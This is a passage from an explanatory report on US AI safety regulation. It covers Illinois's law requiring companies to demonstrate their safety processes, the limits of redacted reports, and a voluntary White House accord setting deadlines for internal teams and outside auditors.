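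The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes operate as intended. That would help show whether companies follow their rules, but a process can operate as intended and still miss a dangerous flaw. The public may also see only part of the evidence, because the company can redact the published report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version.

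The earliest American deadline comes from a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a one-page accord with the White House, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. President Trump called the approach corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, to set dates. The companies are supposed to have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of their models by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

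Monitoring model safety is broader than checking compliance with a framework, so these auditors could in principle examine more than those in Illinois. But the terms CNA reported don't specify what access the auditors will get, how independent they must be or whether they will publish anything. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. The government is in a weak position to check the results. The federal centre that assesses AI models had no permanent leader in early November and had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported.
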